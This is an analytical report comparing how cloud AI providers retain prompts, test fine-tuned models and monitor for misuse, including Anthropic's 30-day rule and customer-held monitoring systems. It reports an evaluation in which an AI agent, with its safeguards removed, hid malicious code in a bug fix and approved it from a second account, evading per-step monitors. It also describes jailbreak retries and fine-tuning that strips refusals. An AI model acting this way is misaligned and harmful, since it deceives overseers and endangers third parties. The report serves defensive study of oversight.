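The hospital's storage bucket must be in the same region as the job, and the hospital gives Bedrock permission to read the letters there. If the hospital has encrypted them with a customer-managed key, it must also let Bedrock decrypt with that key, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*. AWS logs what its services do on a customer's behalf and shows the customer the log, so the hospital should be able to see when Bedrock used the key.

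Bedrock then trains a private copy of the base model. Amazon encrypts stored data, and the hospital can choose its own key for the tuned model when it sets up the job, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*. But AWS warns customers not to put confidential information in names or tags, because that text may end up in billing or diagnostic logs.

This separation also stops the developer from opening a fine-tune's training file, testing the tuned model or looking for misuse in the prompts, so the developer depends on Amazon for these checks. In April 2026, the main edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that Amazon might share anonymised classifier results with developers. Anthropic could learn from these results that harmful requests were rising, but not what anyone had asked.

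A developer can still build a safeguard into the training software before handing it over. For instance, the software could add examples of safe behaviour to every job, which greatly reduced harmful answers when Qi and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What can Amazon's own staff reach?

Amazon uses the term "zero operator access" for preventing its own employees from accessing customer data. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, written in December 2025 by the engineer who leads the project, describes how this works in Mantle, the newer system that runs models on Bedrock. Amazon's engineers can't sign in to the machines because Amazon left out the tools for doing so. Every software update needs a verified signature before it can run. The machines that handle prompts and weights also produce attestations, which are chip-signed statements showing which software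 is running.

Mantle offers more protection from a curious employee than Microsoft's default system, where a reviewer with a manager's approval can open a customer's request. It protects customers less from Amazon itself than from individual employees, because Amazon decides what software to sign. The post doesn't describe a way for customers to check the attestations themselves, so they have to trust Amazon's account of the design.

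The post is also about running models, and doesn't say whether the machines that train them work the same way. It describes a weaker standard for Bedrock in general, under which engineers get only the access they need for a task, for a limited time, and Amazon logs and audits what they do. So the hospital should ask which standard covers the training job, and whether its tuned model will run on Mantle afterwards.

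By November 2026, AWS was describing all of Bedrock as having zero operator access, "subject to" exceptions for abuse detection. Under those exceptions, Amazon stores some traffic in a form that its systems, and in a few cases its employees, can read.

### From no storage to some storage

In April 2026, Amazon still promised that its abuse detection was fully automated, with no human review and no storage of prompts or outputs. Classifiers labeled each prompt and output with a type of harm and a confidence level. Amazon then looked for recurring problems in those labels, which let it monitor across requests without keeping the text. It said the classifiers "may" cover models tuned on Bedrock, so neither a hospital using such a model nor its regulator could be sure that they did.

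Under contract terms that Amazon changed on June 1, Bedrock may store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations, and Amazon may review apparent child sexual abuse material before reporting it (ConductAtlas, 2026). Amazon's documentation applies the 30-day storage only to certain models. This difference matters legally because Amazon could extend storage to more models by editing the documentation, without changing the contract.

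According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can protect themselves by setting their retention mode to "none", which makes Bedrock refuse any request to a model that requires storage. A doctor at the hospital may find the refusal inconvenient, but Amazon doesn't keep the notes. An administrator can also stop everyone else in the organisation from choosing a more permissive mode.

The hospital doesn't need to apply for zero retention on models that already permit it, which makes this simpler than the exemptions at Microsoft and OpenAI. It has to set the mode separately in each region. The setting covers only prompts and outputs, not the training file in the hospital's bucket or the tuned model in Amazon's storage.

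### What Amazon may ask of a flagged customer

If Bedrock's software finds a possible violation, Amazon may email the customer to ask how it uses the service and whether it complies with the rules. Amazon can suspend a customer that doesn't reply. The email goes to the address on the account, so a hospital could lose access to its drafting tool if nobody checks that inbox.

The May 2026 version of Amazon's general terms lets it reasonably request "information or other materials" related to a customer's content to verify compliance (AWS, 2026). Amazon could probably use this clause to ask for part of a training file, not only an explanation. The hospital would have more control than if an Amazon employee opened a stored log, because it could choose which letters to send and remove the names first. But a malicious customer could send invented, harmless examples, and if Amazon had stored nothing,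 it would have little to compare them with.

The same terms give customers two business days to remove material after Amazon tells them it believes the material breaks the law or the contract. Amazon can act sooner if the material is illegal or threatens its services.

### The exception for OpenAI's models

Bedrock also sells access to OpenAI's closed models. If a classifier flags traffic to these models, Amazon keeps it for up to 30 days, and software examines it again after the request ends. Amazon doesn't pass the traffic to OpenAI, and it mentions human review only for certain Claude models and for apparent child abuse images. OpenAI's own default is broader because it allows logging of unflagged traffic.

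Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for full zero data retention on OpenAI's models. Amazon doesn't publish the eligibility criteria, but it says it decides each request for a particular account and model "in coordination with the model provider". OpenAI may therefore influence which requests are approved, even though it never sees the customers' prompts.

The rule about OpenAI appears in the November 2026 documentation for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, and Amazon warns that services may differ by region. The main edition's data retention page, from the same month, doesn't name OpenAI but describes a compatible arrangement, in which Amazon may keep data from some models for safety purposes and the model's developer doesn't receive it. Customers outside the sovereign cloud would still need to confirm that the OpenAI rule applies to them.

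A European customer should also check where its requests run. If the customer lets Bedrock spread requests across regions, Amazon stores the retained text in whichever region processed the request.

### Who tested the tuned Claude models?

In July 2024, Anthropic began letting customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock. The service became generally available that November, but only in Amazon's Oregon region, and it accepted at most 10,000 examples. To use it, a German hospital would have had to copy its letters to the United States and leave out at least half of them.

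In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Anthropic promised that training data would stay in the customer's AWS environment and that its technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". Anthropic didn't explain the technique or describe a safety test. Amazon's launch article covered each step of setting up a job but didn't mention a safety test either. According to the article, Amazon's experts had been helping customers tune Claude on their own data since early 2024, so those experts may well have seen some of that data.

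Amazon's later documentation provides better evidence of testing. Its troubleshooting guide includes an error message for jobs in which automated tests find material that may break Anthropic's terms, with advice to check the training data. In April 2026, Amazon also warned that customers might have to pay for a tuning job that failed because automated tests found "model responses" inconsistent with a developer's terms. Together, these suggest that Bedrock checks both the training file and the tuned model, at least for Claude.

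If the tests took place inside the accounts that Anthropic can't enter, Amazon must have run them, though Anthropic may have written them. Neither company publishes the tests' categories or thresholds. The November documentation for the European Sovereign Cloud doesn't include the warning about failed jobs, so it's less clear whether Amazon still tests tuned models.

A scan that looks only for offensive text would reject some legitimate jobs, because training a model to detect offensive comments requires examples of them. Anthropic demonstrated the service by training Haiku to recognise insults, threats and explicit content in online comments, which raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%.

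Ayala (2025) reported in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that Microsoft's scan on Azure had rejected data for a classifier because some examples were violent, although the organisation already had approval to modify its content filters. The error message listed the line numbers of some offending examples, making it more helpful than Microsoft's sample message.

Haiku was still the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune in May 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude Fine-Tuning Patterns on Amazon Bedrock (2026)*, a guide by the vendor CallSphere. The model was more than two years old by then, so a customer should check that Amazon still accepts new fine-tuning jobs for it.

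### Amazon's own models and Nova Forge

Customers can also tune Nova, Amazon's family of closed models. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* lists three methods: ordinary training on pairs of inputs and outputs, reinforcement fine-tuning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

The separate accounts protect the hospital less here because Amazon is both the developer and the cloud host, so there is no outside company to keep out. Amazon still promises not to use customer data to train its shared models.

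According to AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models*, a customer can use logs of its own earlier requests as training data for reinforcement fine-tuning of Nova 2 Lite. The hospital would first have to keep such logs, which would give it another store of patients' notes to protect and eventually delete.

Bedrock gives customers more than a pass or fail result for distillation jobs. AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* describes a report that lists the accepted and rejected prompts, with a reason for each rejection. The reasons may be unrelated to safety, but a similar report would be useful to customers whose data fails a safety check.

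Amazon also lets approved businesses relax Nova's content moderation in four areas it calls safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Controls that protect children and privacy stay on, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). At launch, the option covered only Nova Lite and Nova Pro. Relaxed settings could help a psychiatric ward whose notes trigger the self-harm rules, but the announcement doesn't link them to data storage or human review.

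Customers can use Nova Forge, a separate service, to build custom models from Nova and run them on SageMaker, Amazon's general machine-learning platform. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* (April 2026) says that the checks are fully automated, involve no human review, and do not store inputs or outputs. As on Bedrock, Amazon looks for patterns in the classifier results, may question the customer, and can suspend access.

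These rules cover a Forge model only once it is in use. They don't mention scanning the training data or testing the model before deployment, so if Amazon does neither, it may not find out that a model is dangerous until someone asks the model for something harmful.

### Google's exemption depends on the contract

Google sells access to its Gemini models through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. If its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, three times the usual limit at OpenAI or Amazon. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and contact the customer. Google keeps the log in the customer's chosen region but doesn't encrypt it with a customer-managed key. If a hospital withdrew its key, Google could therefore still read any patients' notes in the log.

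These rules apply only to customers on Google's standard online terms. A customer with a Master Agreement is exempt from the logging by default, without having to show that its data is sensitive, so a small clinic on the online terms gets less protection than an advertising company with a signed contract. Google probably learns more about who the customer is from the contract, but not what a tuned model can do.

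The clinic may also be unable to get an exemption from prompt storage. In August 2026, Google Cloud still offered a form for requesting one and promised not to store prompts for approved accounts. By late November, its abuse-monitoring rules for ordinary Gemini models no longer mentioned the form. Google may still grant exceptions, but a customer on the online terms shouldn't count on one.

Even with an exemption from abuse logging, Google retains some customer data by default. Gemini keeps prompts, outputs and values computed from them for up to 24 hours to answer similar requests faster. For some models, part of this cache is on disk, where customer-managed keys don't cover it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains how to turn the cache off. For zero retention, the hospital would also have to turn off storage in the Interactions API, which saves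 conversations by default, and avoid Gemini's standard link to Google Search, which keeps queries for up to three days.

Google has a different rule for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), the only model it currently labels a "Google Frontier Model". Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own cloud environment. Software breaks the text into "anonymized shingles" (shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of words used to match similar passages) and looks for patterns of use. No employee may read the logs of a customer with a Master Agreement.

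Google says these logs meet its standard for zero data retention, even though it may keep the prompts for a month. OpenAI uses the same term to mean that it keeps prompts out of its abuse-monitoring logs. A law firm that has promised a client zero retention could therefore break its promise by relying on Google's label. Some customers may still find Google's arrangement acceptable because it allows monitoring across requests without a human reader.

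For OpenAI's newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Master Agreement customers are not automatically exempt, and zero data retention (ZDR) for a project requires the model developer's approval. In August, Google's rules mentioned only its own tools for analysing these logs, but by November they also mentioned tools run by the models' developers. Bedrock keeps only flagged OpenAI traffic and shares none of it with OpenAI, so a customer using the same model on both clouds would get more confidentiality from Amazon. Similar rules apply to Anthropic's strongest models.

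### Tuning a Gemini model

In October 2026, Google Cloud listed tuning for four of its main Gemini models: 3.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite. It did not list tuning for Gemini 4 Argon or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud says a tuning job produces a new model by combining newly learned parameters with the original ones. Like a LoRA adapter, the new parameters could store parts of the hospital's letters.

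Google promises not to train any model on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction. A tuning job is such an instruction, and it requires the hospital to give Google its letters. Google's guide to zero retention doesn't discuss training files or tuned weights. A Master Agreement therefore settles who may read the hospital's daily prompts, but the hospital still has to ask who may open the training file, how long Google keeps any copy, and whether the hospital's own key can protect the tuned model.

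Google's abuse-monitoring rules cover its generative AI services as a whole, so the classifiers probably apply to tuned Gemini models. The rules contain nothing about scanning a training file or testing a tuned model before use. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation after training, but it is an optional preview feature, so a customer trying to remove Gemini's safeguards could skip it.

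Under Google's published rules, a customer with a Master Agreement could tune a Gemini model and use it without Google scanning the training file, testing the model or storing prompts for abuse monitoring. This would help keep the customer's data confidential, but Google would have to rely on real-time classifiers and what it knows about the customer. Google may also run checks that it doesn't describe.

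### The four providers compared

The table shows the default terms for the models that customers can tune, except where it names another model. An automated check marked "yes" may still give inconsistent results. The OpenAI customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* reported that the same file passed for GPT-3.5 and failed for GPT-4.1 mini.

| | Training data checked? | Tuned model tested? | Human review possible? | Exemption available? |
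|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Yes, for four kinds of harm | Yes, for the same four | Yes, for flagged use | Yes, with approval |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, in 13 categories | Yes | Yes, with approval, but files stay stored |
| Bedrock | Yes for Claude; unclear for Nova | Probably for Claude; unclear for Nova | Not for most models, except apparent child abuse images | Rarely needed; ZDR on request for OpenAI's models |
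| Google Cloud | Not stated | Optional evaluation only | Yes, on the online terms | Automatic with a Master Agreement |

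## Why did providers restrict zero retention for their strongest models in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI concluded that checking requests one at a time can miss serious misuse, and that this matters more as models get better at hacking and biology. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers of its strongest models to accept 30 days of data storage, even if they had a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. Many objected, and both companies have since designed systems in which customers can hold the data themselves and only software reads it. The providers don't list any of these models as available for fine-tuning, so the dispute mainly affects customers who replace a tuned model with a newer one.

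### How Anthropic arrived at the 30-day rule

Anthropic had hinted at the change months earlier. Its *Previous goals* page shows that on February 19 it set out to decide which customers should get which retention terms. It wrote that offering zero data retention to everyone "would greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts". It finished an internal report on March 29, and on May 5 it disclosed a major project to change retention for "certain future models". Customers who followed the page had five weeks' warning of a change but didn't know the terms.

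On June 9, Anthropic applied the new rule to its first Covered Models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It uses this label for models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, in ways that would make misuse more dangerous. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, and any commercial customer can use it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, added on August 31, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on November 9.

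The rule covers prompts and outputs on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. The data is deleted automatically after 30 days, unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Covered Models* calls the 30 days a minimum.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when software flags something. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

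The rule overrode existing ZDR agreements only for Covered Models, so customers could keep zero retention on older Claude models. On Anthropic's own platform, customers divide their accounts into workspaces and set retention for each one. The hospital could let its programmers use Fable 5 in one workspace and keep patients' notes in another that has ZDR and an older model. A request to Fable 5 from the ZDR workspace would fail with an error, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. If a workspace uses customer-managed keys, the customer can't turn retention off once it is on.

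### Misuse spread over many requests

According to Forrester, Fable 5 could already block questions about hacking, biology and chemistry in real time and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic wanted stored data as a second layer because "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests," as it wrote on its support page. In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic called the rule "essential to detect and prevent" such attacks.

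One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A classifier with no memory might block 299 of them and let the next one through, with no record that the same account had made the earlier attempts.

In other cases, no single request looks suspicious. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A student might ask either question. An attack can also span several sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between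 sessions.

The person misusing a model may not be the customer. Anthropic has seen attackers use a stolen account or API key against the customer it belonged to, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is a good answer to customers who argue that they are trustworthy enough to be exempt, because a thief who has an honest bank's key will get the bank's exemption too.

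The model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute removed the usual safeguards and ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, described by ai.rud.is, an agent registered accounts, offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, and used a second account to approve it. Opening an account, fixing a bug and approving a change are routine steps, so a monitor that judged each one separately could easily miss the plan. The tests took place after the June rule, so they can't explain why Anthropic introduced it, but they do strengthen the case for keeping it.

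It is harder to tell how much the stored data helps. ai.rud.is gives no count of stolen-credential attacks beyond "several", and stored text is useful only if something examines it. Anthropic's monitoring software sampled just 0.2% of one category of the company's internal traffic.

Keeping records also lets a provider check for misuse after a safeguard fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, a faulty setting left about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's outside data-labelling workers without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. It also stopped Anthropic from logging what those classifiers would have flagged. Once it discovered the gap, Anthropic ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept, which would have been impossible with zero retention. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning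 misuse in them.

### What can 20 requests show?

A short calculation shows why weak evidence can add up. Suppose one account in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious account is 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to ask what security tools can detect. Before any request, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 999. Under Bayes' rule, each such request multiplies the odds by 1.5, as long as the requests are independent. After n requests, the odds are

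1.5ⁿ / 999.

One request raises the probability from 0.10% to 0.15%, which is too little to act on. Ten requests raise it to about 5%, and 20 raise it to about 77%. A provider that retains nothing between requests never gets above 0.15%. Even at 77%, almost one in four flagged accounts would belong to an honest customer.

One innocent fact can explain all of an account's requests, so real requests are not independent. A company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses will ask about security tools every day. Its first request suggests what kind of company it is, and the next 19 add very little. If the 20 requests contained only as much information as five independent ones, the probability would be about 0.75% instead of 77%. Similarly, the hospital's psychiatric ward explains all of its hundreds of notes about self-harm.

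The calculation also assumes that every request is evidence of misuse. Most accounts send many ordinary requests, which are evidence against it, and an attacker can add some on purpose. A monitoring system that counted only the suspicious requests would flag the provider's largest customers, who send so many requests that some will look suspicious by chance.

A provider could do this arithmetic without storing any text, by keeping one running score per account. Amazon uses classifier labels on Bedrock in a similar way. However, a score can't show whether the 20 requests share an innocent explanation. It also works badly for Houze's example, where the first question becomes suspicious only after the second arrives. If the provider has kept only a low score for the first question, its software can't read the two together. These are the better arguments for storing the text, but they don't establish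 who should hold it.

### What customers objected to

In the risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would endanger its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them.

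The GDPR covers only personal data, so Willing's further claim that storing proprietary data violates it is too broad. Even for patients' notes, the GDPR allows a 30-day log if there is a good reason.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more practical objections, gathered from more than 100 companies. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, update its contracts, and follow its internal rules on storing and auditing the data. Many customers accepted human review of flagged material but wanted their own employees to do it. Strict rules limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and the customer's staff already have the training and clearance.

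Not every customer complained in public. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, which reproduces Anthropic's announcement of the rule, quotes the security chief of the payments company Stripe praising Anthropic's transparency about data handling. Stripe later also endorsed the rule's replacement, because it would keep the logs in Stripe's own part of Amazon's cloud.

Competition probably sped up the change. OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. The next day, Anthropic employee Sholto Douglas appeared to confirm reports that monitoring would move to infrastructure that customers control, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. By September 2, Anthropic had announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic had already been designing EFS with customers, so OpenAI's preview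 can't have been the only reason.

Anthropic still requires retention by default, despite Willing's headline that it dropped the requirement. It offered temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 to eligible customers until they could move to EFS, and later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. The offer covers only a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. A hospital drafting its own letters might qualify, but a software company selling a letter-drafting tool to hospitals would need separate terms.

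### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

When the hospital uses EFS, its prompts and the model's answers go into storage in its own cloud account. The hospital chooses the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps its own audit log. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners retain copies once they have transferred the data. The provider therefore still handles the text before the transfer.

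Automated systems then scan a rolling window of the stored traffic for stolen or leaked credentials and for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The hospital's security team can collect the alert from the hospital's storage or through an API, look up the original requests and decide what to do.

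Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A hospital that wants no outside readers should confirm that all three are on, because the provider's staff may still be able to review data that the hospital stores. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store, read, write and move the data. The hospital also needs employees who can investigate an alert, which may be a bigger cost for a small clinic.

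Kovacs (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, that EFS had entered public beta that month. It works on Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock and Google-managed services, the cloud host runs the monitoring and the data stays in the host's environment.

This design works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals the hospital's key or an agent goes beyond its instructions, the hospital will want to know and has every reason to act. The design works much less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the people who caused it. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether it receives any signal of its own. It does limit EFS to eligible customers, and it names large banks, payment companies and software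 firms, which are less likely than a new, unknown account to be fronts for an attacker.

An attack spread over several customers may also be harder to detect if each customer's records are stored separately. The software can connect one hospital's sessions, but it may not detect that the same attacker is using keys stolen from five hospitals. Anthropic argued for retention partly because it wanted to compare activity across accounts. It could still do this by sharing limited signals between the separate stores, though its announcement doesn't mention doing so.

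Anthropic may eventually need fewer human reviewers for other customers too. According to its safety roadmap, it aims to have by January 1, 2027 a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

### OpenAI's two versions

Private Safety Processing also uses software to look for patterns across related requests, and it comes in two forms. In the ZDR form, prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls. In Private Retention, OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI was still developing Private Retention when it previewed the system.

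The difference between Private Retention and the ZDR form matters most to a customer that has promised its clients that no supplier will keep their documents. Private Retention would break that promise, even if nobody at OpenAI could read the files. A court could also order OpenAI to preserve the encrypted files, as the New York court did with OpenAI's ordinary logs in 2025, although OpenAI would need the customer's key to decrypt them. With the ZDR form, a court would have to get the stored text from the customer.

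When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer gets the full alert and investigates with its own records. To appeal, it can send OpenAI some of the relevant material. OpenAI's staff don't see the content unless the customer shares it, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse.

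| | EFS | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer | OpenAI |
| Who controls the keys? | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer | The customer |
| What analyses it? | Software run by Anthropic, or by the cloud host on Bedrock and Google | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software |
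| What does the developer learn? | Not stated in the announcement | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who investigates? | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| How can the customer appeal? | Not stated in the announcement | By sharing evidence | By sharing evidence |

Because OpenAI receives its own signal, it can act against a dishonest customer who ignores every alert, but appeals become harder to handle. If the software reports a severe biological risk at a hospital studying an outbreak, the hospital can either send OpenAI confidential notes to show that its work is legitimate or keep them private and perhaps lose access. A redacted sample might be enough, but OpenAI would have to trust the hospital to choose it fairly.

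In both systems, the monitoring software must read decrypted text. Customers therefore have to trust that it does only what the provider promises, unless protected hardware can prove it. OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September, but the details were not yet public at the time of the preview, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems. Updates are a problem because a new version of the monitoring software may handle a customer's data differently from the version the customer checked and approved.

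Neither company says in its announcement what share of attacks its system catches or how often it raises false alarms. Customers can tell from the announcements who will hold their data, but not whether the monitoring works as well as the 30-day store it is meant to replace.

### Using Claude through Amazon

Amazon's April promise not to store prompts or have people review them on Bedrock no longer covers these models. By early November, AWS was keeping all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff could read what a classifier had flagged. Amazon doesn't share the stored text with Anthropic, so the hospital has to trust only Amazon with it.

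The retained data stays with Amazon when customers use Bedrock, but on "Claude Platform on AWS", Anthropic handles it under the same controls as on its own platform.

Amazon's terms let customers with temporary ZDR who are eligible for EFS keep zero retention through December 31, 2026. After that, Amazon will store all their traffic for up to 30 days. In November, Amazon was planning to let EFS customers use their own keys and storage buckets. A hospital that relies on the temporary arrangement should set up its own storage before the new year or stop sending patients' notes to these models. The terms come from the documentation for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud and don't mention Fable 5.2, so customers of that model or in other regions should ask Amazon whether the same date applies.

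### Does the dispute reach tuned models?

The restrictions on zero retention don't yet directly affect hosted fine-tuning. *Covered Models* doesn't mention fine-tuning, and the newest Claude and OpenAI models listed for tuning, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5, are older than the models in dispute. The hospital's tuned GPT-4.1 is therefore outside Anthropic's 30-day rule, and its confidentiality still depends on the older exemptions.

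But many customers are about to leave those older models. When OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 in January, the hospital might switch to prompting an untuned Fable 5.2. The provider would then store current patients' notes for at least 30 days unless the hospital had EFS or temporary ZDR. If the hospital had an exemption for its tuned model, its daily requests could become less confidential after the switch.

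If Anthropic ever let customers fine-tune a Covered Model, the retention rule would probably apply to the tuned version, since Anthropic says these policies "follow the model" to every platform. The rule covers only prompts and outputs, so Anthropic would need separate terms for the training file and the tuned weights. Anthropic would also have more reason to monitor, because fine-tuning could weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. Fable's extra protection comes largely from separate classifiers, which fine-tuning wouldn't alter. But if the model refused less, the classifiers would have to stop requests that the original model would have refused, and any they missed would be more likely to get a harmful answer.

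## What safety is lost when the provider keeps no records?

A provider that keeps no prompts or outputs can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but it loses much of its ability to investigate afterwards, for example to check whether an alarm was correct or how far an attack went. This loss is more serious with a fine-tuned model, which may no longer refuse dangerous requests. However, the provider usually still has the model and can test it again later.

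| What the provider does | Without stored text | What changes if the model is tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a request at once | Survives | The classifier may be the only barrier left |
| Has a person check a flag | Ends, unless the customer supplies the text | Testing the model can help sort the flags |
| Searches past use for a newly discovered threat | Ends for prompts and outputs | The provider can still run a new test on the model |
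| Reconstructs an incident | Weakens | The training file, if it still exists, may show what the customer wanted |
| Hears an appeal | Weakens, because the customer chooses the evidence | The provider can rerun disputed prompts |
| Improves its classifiers | Weakens, because it has to learn from other customers | Mistakes that only tuned models cause are harder to find |

### Blocking without a memory

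A real-time classifier needs only the request it is checking, and it can be quite effective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of its weakest, which Anthropic judged gave only limited help.

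The model's refusals normally stop some of the harmful requests that a classifier misses. In one case, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian hacker's openly malicious requests. Suppose a classifier stops 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 45 of the other 50. Five requests then get an answer, but if fine-tuning has removed the refusals, all 50 get one. The real difference is probably smaller than tenfold, because wording that gets past the classifier may also get past the model's refusals.

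Refusals also make an attacker easier to notice. Someone who has to try 50 versions of a forbidden request stands out even if the system only counts flags. If the model no longer refuses, the attacker gets an answer from the first version that passes the classifier.

### A hundred false alarms

Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 exempt tuned deployments, 10 of which are abusive. Each month, a classifier catches 95% of the abusive deployments and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags about 9.5 abusive deployments and 100 innocent ones, so roughly one flag in twelve is correct.

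Employees could probably settle most of these cases quickly if they could read the flagged requests. Reviewing all 109 cases would take about 27 hours at 15 minutes each. But nobody may read the requests under the exemption, and every alternative is worse in some way.

The provider could suspend every flagged deployment. This would stop nearly all the abuse but cut off 100 honest customers, perhaps including the hospital that drafts discharge letters, whose psychiatric notes might trigger the classifier. The provider could also raise the classifier's threshold for flagging. If the new setting caught 60% of abusive deployments and flagged 0.1% of innocent ones, it would produce six correct flags and ten false ones, and miss four abusive deployments.

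A second automated check on live traffic might do better. If it confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, about nine abusive and five innocent deployments would remain flagged. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes. If they were trained on similar examples, both might misclassify psychiatric notes.

The provider could also send its own harmful requests to each flagged model. A model that answers them is more worrying, but its owner may have weakened the safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can have this effect.

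Finally, the provider can ask the customer, though it can't check the answer against stored text. If the answer is unconvincing, the provider could limit the customer's requests or ask for permission to review future ones.

The right response to a flag depends on the possible harm. If the classifier flags possible work on a biological weapon, the provider may be justified in suspending the customer before investigating, even though the flag is probably wrong. For offensive language, a second check and an email would be more proportionate.

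False alarms also accumulate over a year. If they fell at random each month, more than 1,100 innocent deployments would be flagged at least once. In practice, the same customers would probably be flagged repeatedly, so once a hospital had explained why its notes set off the alarm, the provider could adjust the classifier for that hospital. But a thief using the hospital's key would then be less likely to be flagged too.

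### Looking back

When a provider learns about a new kind of attack, it can search past traffic for earlier examples only if it stored the text. Anthropic did a similar search when it rescanned its data-labelling workers' transcripts.

Most default logs go back only 30 days, so a provider that grants an exemption loses only a month of history. But a month can cover a whole attack. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who spent a month attacking European political organisations, using only stolen API keys.

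The provider can run a new test on every version of a tuned model it still stores. The test may show that a model will write a newly discovered type of malware, but not whether anyone asked it to. If the customer has deleted the model, the provider can't run the test.

Reconstructing an incident also depends heavily on content. Anthropic investigated a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons and split the work across sessions to hide its purpose. It identified three weapons programmes and a rocket test that apparently failed. It also found that the group had built simulation tools that would keep working without Claude, so banning the group's accounts would not end the project. Anthropic doesn't describe the records it used, but a count of the group's requests could not have revealed any of this.

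In the bird flu case, Anthropic says it examined the exchanges, which ran to thousands of messages, in detail. From this it concluded that Claude had mostly helped with clerical work, study design and data analysis. With only a message count, the company might have wrongly assumed that a much more dangerous project was under way, or failed to notice a real one.

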